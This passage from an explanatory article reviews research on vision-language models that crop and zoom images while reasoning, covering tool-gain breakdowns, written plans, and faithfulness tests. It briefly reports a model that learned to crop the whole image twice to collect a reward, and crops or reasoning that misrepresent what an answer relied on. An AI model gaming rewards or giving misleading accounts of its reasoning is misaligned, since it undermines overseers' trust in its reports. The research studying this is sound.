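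On V\*Bench, running the untrained model in tool mode lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 62.8%, a loss of 34 questions. Training recovered most of that loss, with or without returned pictures, but on average neither trained copy matched the untrained model answering directly. The experiment therefore shows that a model doesn't need returned pictures to recover most of the accuracy it loses in tool mode. It can't show what produces a gain over direct answering, because on average there wasn't one.

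This also explains what happened when Shao and colleagues continued training both copies with reinforcement learning. By step 300, the copy that received pictures had stopped using the tool and answered directly. This was reasonable because the reward depended on the correctness and format of the answer, and direct answering worked well. The copy that received notes still used the tool on 75% of questions at step 800, but continued tool use didn't make it better overall. Its V\*Bench score reached 81.7%, while its CV-Bench 3D score dropped to 56.8%, and its average over the six tests was about 69.

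These experiments used one small model and one run per condition. Results could differ with a stronger model or one trained longer with the tool.

### How much of a trained model's gain comes from the tool

When a model improves after training with a crop tool, it is tempting to credit the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the tool's contribution from general improvement by testing every saved version of a model twice, once with the tool and once without. The difference between the two accuracies is the tool's effect at that stage:

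G = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it

They split G into four parts, according to whether the model called the tool and whether its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

G = fixed after a call + fixed without a call − broken after a call − broken without a call

The breakdown includes answers without a tool call because describing a tool in the prompt can change an answer even when the model never uses it. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without the tool. When the tool is available, it fixes 60 wrong answers after a call and 10 without one, and breaks 20 right answers after a call and 5 without one. The tool's net effect is 60 + 10 − 20 − 5 = 45 questions, or 4.5 percentage points. This invented example shows how a modest net effect can hide many changes in both directions.

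During training, any change in accuracy with the tool equals the change in accuracy without it plus the change in G, the gap between the two accuracies. Ma and colleagues summed the size of each component over 1,600 training steps and six tests with fine detail. The change in G made up 0.30 of the total for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The rest was improvement that also appeared without the tool.

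The share reflects size but not direction, so it doesn't measure benefit. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool's effect grew more favourable during training. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because the model's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it. When the researchers trained both models with the same method but no tool, accuracy without the tool was almost the same, at 64.4% compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% compared with 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. Practice on detailed images seems to have taught the models to read them better, whether or not they could crop.

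Training mostly made the tool less harmful. With the tool, the models turned steadily fewer right answers into wrong ones, while the number of wrong answers they corrected levelled off or declined. Part of that decline occurs because a better model leaves fewer wrong answers to correct, and those that remain are harder. Ma and colleagues inspected some of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong throughout training. They judged that the model should have called the tool in 82 of 100 failures where it had not. In 99 failures where it had, the crop was wrong in 52 and showed enough to answer the question in 37.

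The same study contains the clearest evidence that a crop tool can help. These are the average scores before reinforcement learning:

| Model | No tool | Tool described but not usable | Tool usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

The cropping tool raised accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen3-VL, which had learned to crop before its release, and lowered it by 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL, which had not. The middle column shows that accuracy falls when a test describes the tool and then blocks it. Using that test as the baseline would therefore overstate the tool's benefit, giving Qwen3-VL an apparent gain of 21.2 points instead of 8.2.

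### Whether the written plan carries the gain

Shao and colleagues suggest that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before any picture comes back. For example, a request to crop the lower-left corner and inspect the handbag already includes where to look and what to look for. If they are right, the returned picture is mostly redundant.

They tested this idea on 1,000 of their training examples by asking Gemini 3 Flash each question with different supporting information. The plan was the model's first block of reasoning and its crop code, without later steps or the final answer.

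| Information given with the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 51.2% |
| Plan only | 73.1% |
| Image only | 73.5% |
| Image and plan | 79.4% |

The plan helped as much as the image. But each plan was written with access to the image, so it can also describe what the image shows. For example, a plan that mentions a white helmet in the lower-left corner answers a question about the helmet's colour. The researchers found the final answer in the crop code in 5 of the 1,000 cases, but a description would more naturally appear in the reasoning text. The result shows that text can carry the information in a picture if the picture has already been read correctly.

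Two further experiments in the paper suggest that the plan is not the source of the gain. In the first, the researchers trained versions of the model on 9,500 records after deleting parts of the plan. Average accuracy on three tests was 73.1% with the full plan, 66.3% with the reasoning but no code, and 61.8% with the code but no reasoning. With both deleted, it was 71.6%, and on V\*Bench that version scored higher than the one with the full plan (79.1% compared with 77.0%). Shao and colleagues explain that a model with nothing to imitate falls back on answering directly. That is probably right, but the full plan still raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points over an empty one.

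The second experiment shuffled the crop coordinates between training examples, so that they pointed to arbitrary places. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 78.6% after training on the shuffled coordinates, 78.3% after training on the correct ones, and 77.9% after training on reasoning without coordinates. If the model had learned where to look from the coordinates, shuffling them should have lowered its score. The model may already know how to locate objects, in which case it would learn little from coordinates in later training.

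*Visual Thoughts* (2025) offers a broader explanation that covers both text and pictures. It uses the term "visual thought" for any intermediate step that passes information from the image to the later reasoning. The step can be a description, a structured list, a marked image or a new picture, and its benefit depends on how clearly and concisely it conveys the information. The paper compares such a step to a computer's cache, which keeps frequently needed data close at hand.

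To test this, the researchers ran models with the intermediate images, without them, and with written descriptions in their place. Images worked better than descriptions at every level of difficulty, and the gap was widest on the hard questions. This fits the idea that images help more when the evidence is hard to put into words, while a sentence is enough for something simple, such as the colour of a helmet. The finding of Shao and colleagues may therefore hold only for easier questions.

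### Whether the tests need the pictures

The most serious objection to the negative results is that the tests left little room for the pictures to improve the answers. Qwen2.5-VL answers 154 of V\*Bench's 191 questions correctly without any tool, so perfect crops could correct at most the other 37 answers. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current tests and say the field lacks tasks in which a written plan can't replace the picture. They suggest tasks that require imagining how an object folds or rotates, or comparing slight differences between drawings.

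Experiments that start from questions the model can't answer alone suggest that models do use the pictures. Ge and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong until it was given a crop. On these, enlarging the right region worked far better than enlarging a random one. Most test questions are not of this kind, so an average over a whole test can show almost no effect even when the crop matters a great deal in a few cases.

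Ma and colleagues found something similar in the answers that tool calls fixed after training. Two people and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each call made sense to a human reader. All three approved of 174 of the 187 calls that fixed an answer for Qwen3-VL, and 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL. The TVI-CoT experiments also suggest that the choice of patches matters, since replacing the chosen patches with random ones pushed the trained model below its starting point.

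### Training models to rely on their crops

The unfaithful crops may also be a product of training, since the usual reward does not check whether a crop supports the answer. Liu and colleagues add a term that does:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 · s · m

Another model receives only the crops, their coordinates and the question, and s is 1 if it answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The size term, m, is the average number of crop tokens in a group of attempts divided by the number in this attempt, capped at 2, so it favours small crops. Since s and m are multiplied, a small crop gets no reward unless it contains enough evidence to answer the question. Without m, the model learned to crop the entire image twice, which always keeps the necessary evidence but adds no information.

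The training improved the crops considerably. GPT-4o judged whether each model's crops supported its answer and whether they were enough to answer the question without the rest of the image.

| Model, V\*Bench | Crops support the answer | Crops are sufficient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2 | 41.0 | 87.4 |
| DeepEyes | 50.0 | 59.4 | 89.0 |
| Model with the new reward | 61.3 | 75.9 | 91.1 |

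The new reward had much less effect on whether the answers depended on the crops. Replacing the crops with noise lowered the trained model's V\*Bench score by 3.1 points, or six questions, compared with about one question for the other two models, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On HR-Bench 4K, noise raised the trained model's score by a point. The model was also less accurate than Pixel-Reasoner on that test (72.4% compared with 76.1%), so better crops did not always lead to better answers.

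The model also became more sensitive to its own text. Mistakes in the written steps lowered its V\*Bench score by 17.8 points, more than either of the others. The direction of change is encouraging, but a model can produce correct crops and still base its answer on something else.

### Reading the pictures as an explanation

The pictures a model requests can mislead readers about how it reached its answer. On V\*Bench's questions about the relative position of two objects, DeepEyes answered 86.8% correctly, but the judge found that its crops supported the answer in only about 10% of cases. Close-ups of two separate objects seldom show which is on the left, so the model probably took the answer from the original photograph.

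A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show whether its answer depends on a picture. See2Think's judge, GPT-5.4, graded whether the reasoning after each key picture used what the picture showed, and 71% of attempts received the top grade. But corrupting the pictures in these attempts substantially lowered accuracy only on 3D scenes, by 15.5 points. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on flat, structured images and rose by 0.7 points on real-world images.

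A developer can run the corruption test to check whether a model uses the pictures, and Image-of-Thought makes this easy because all the pictures enter in one call. In the shelf example, the developer would repeat the answering call with an enlargement of the sugar jar in place of the salt jar. They would need several runs with each picture to separate the effect of the swap from ordinary variation. If the model still answers "salt", it is reading the label from the original photograph or guessing. If it switches to "sugar", it is using the enlargement, so it will also be wrong whenever the detector picks the wrong jar.
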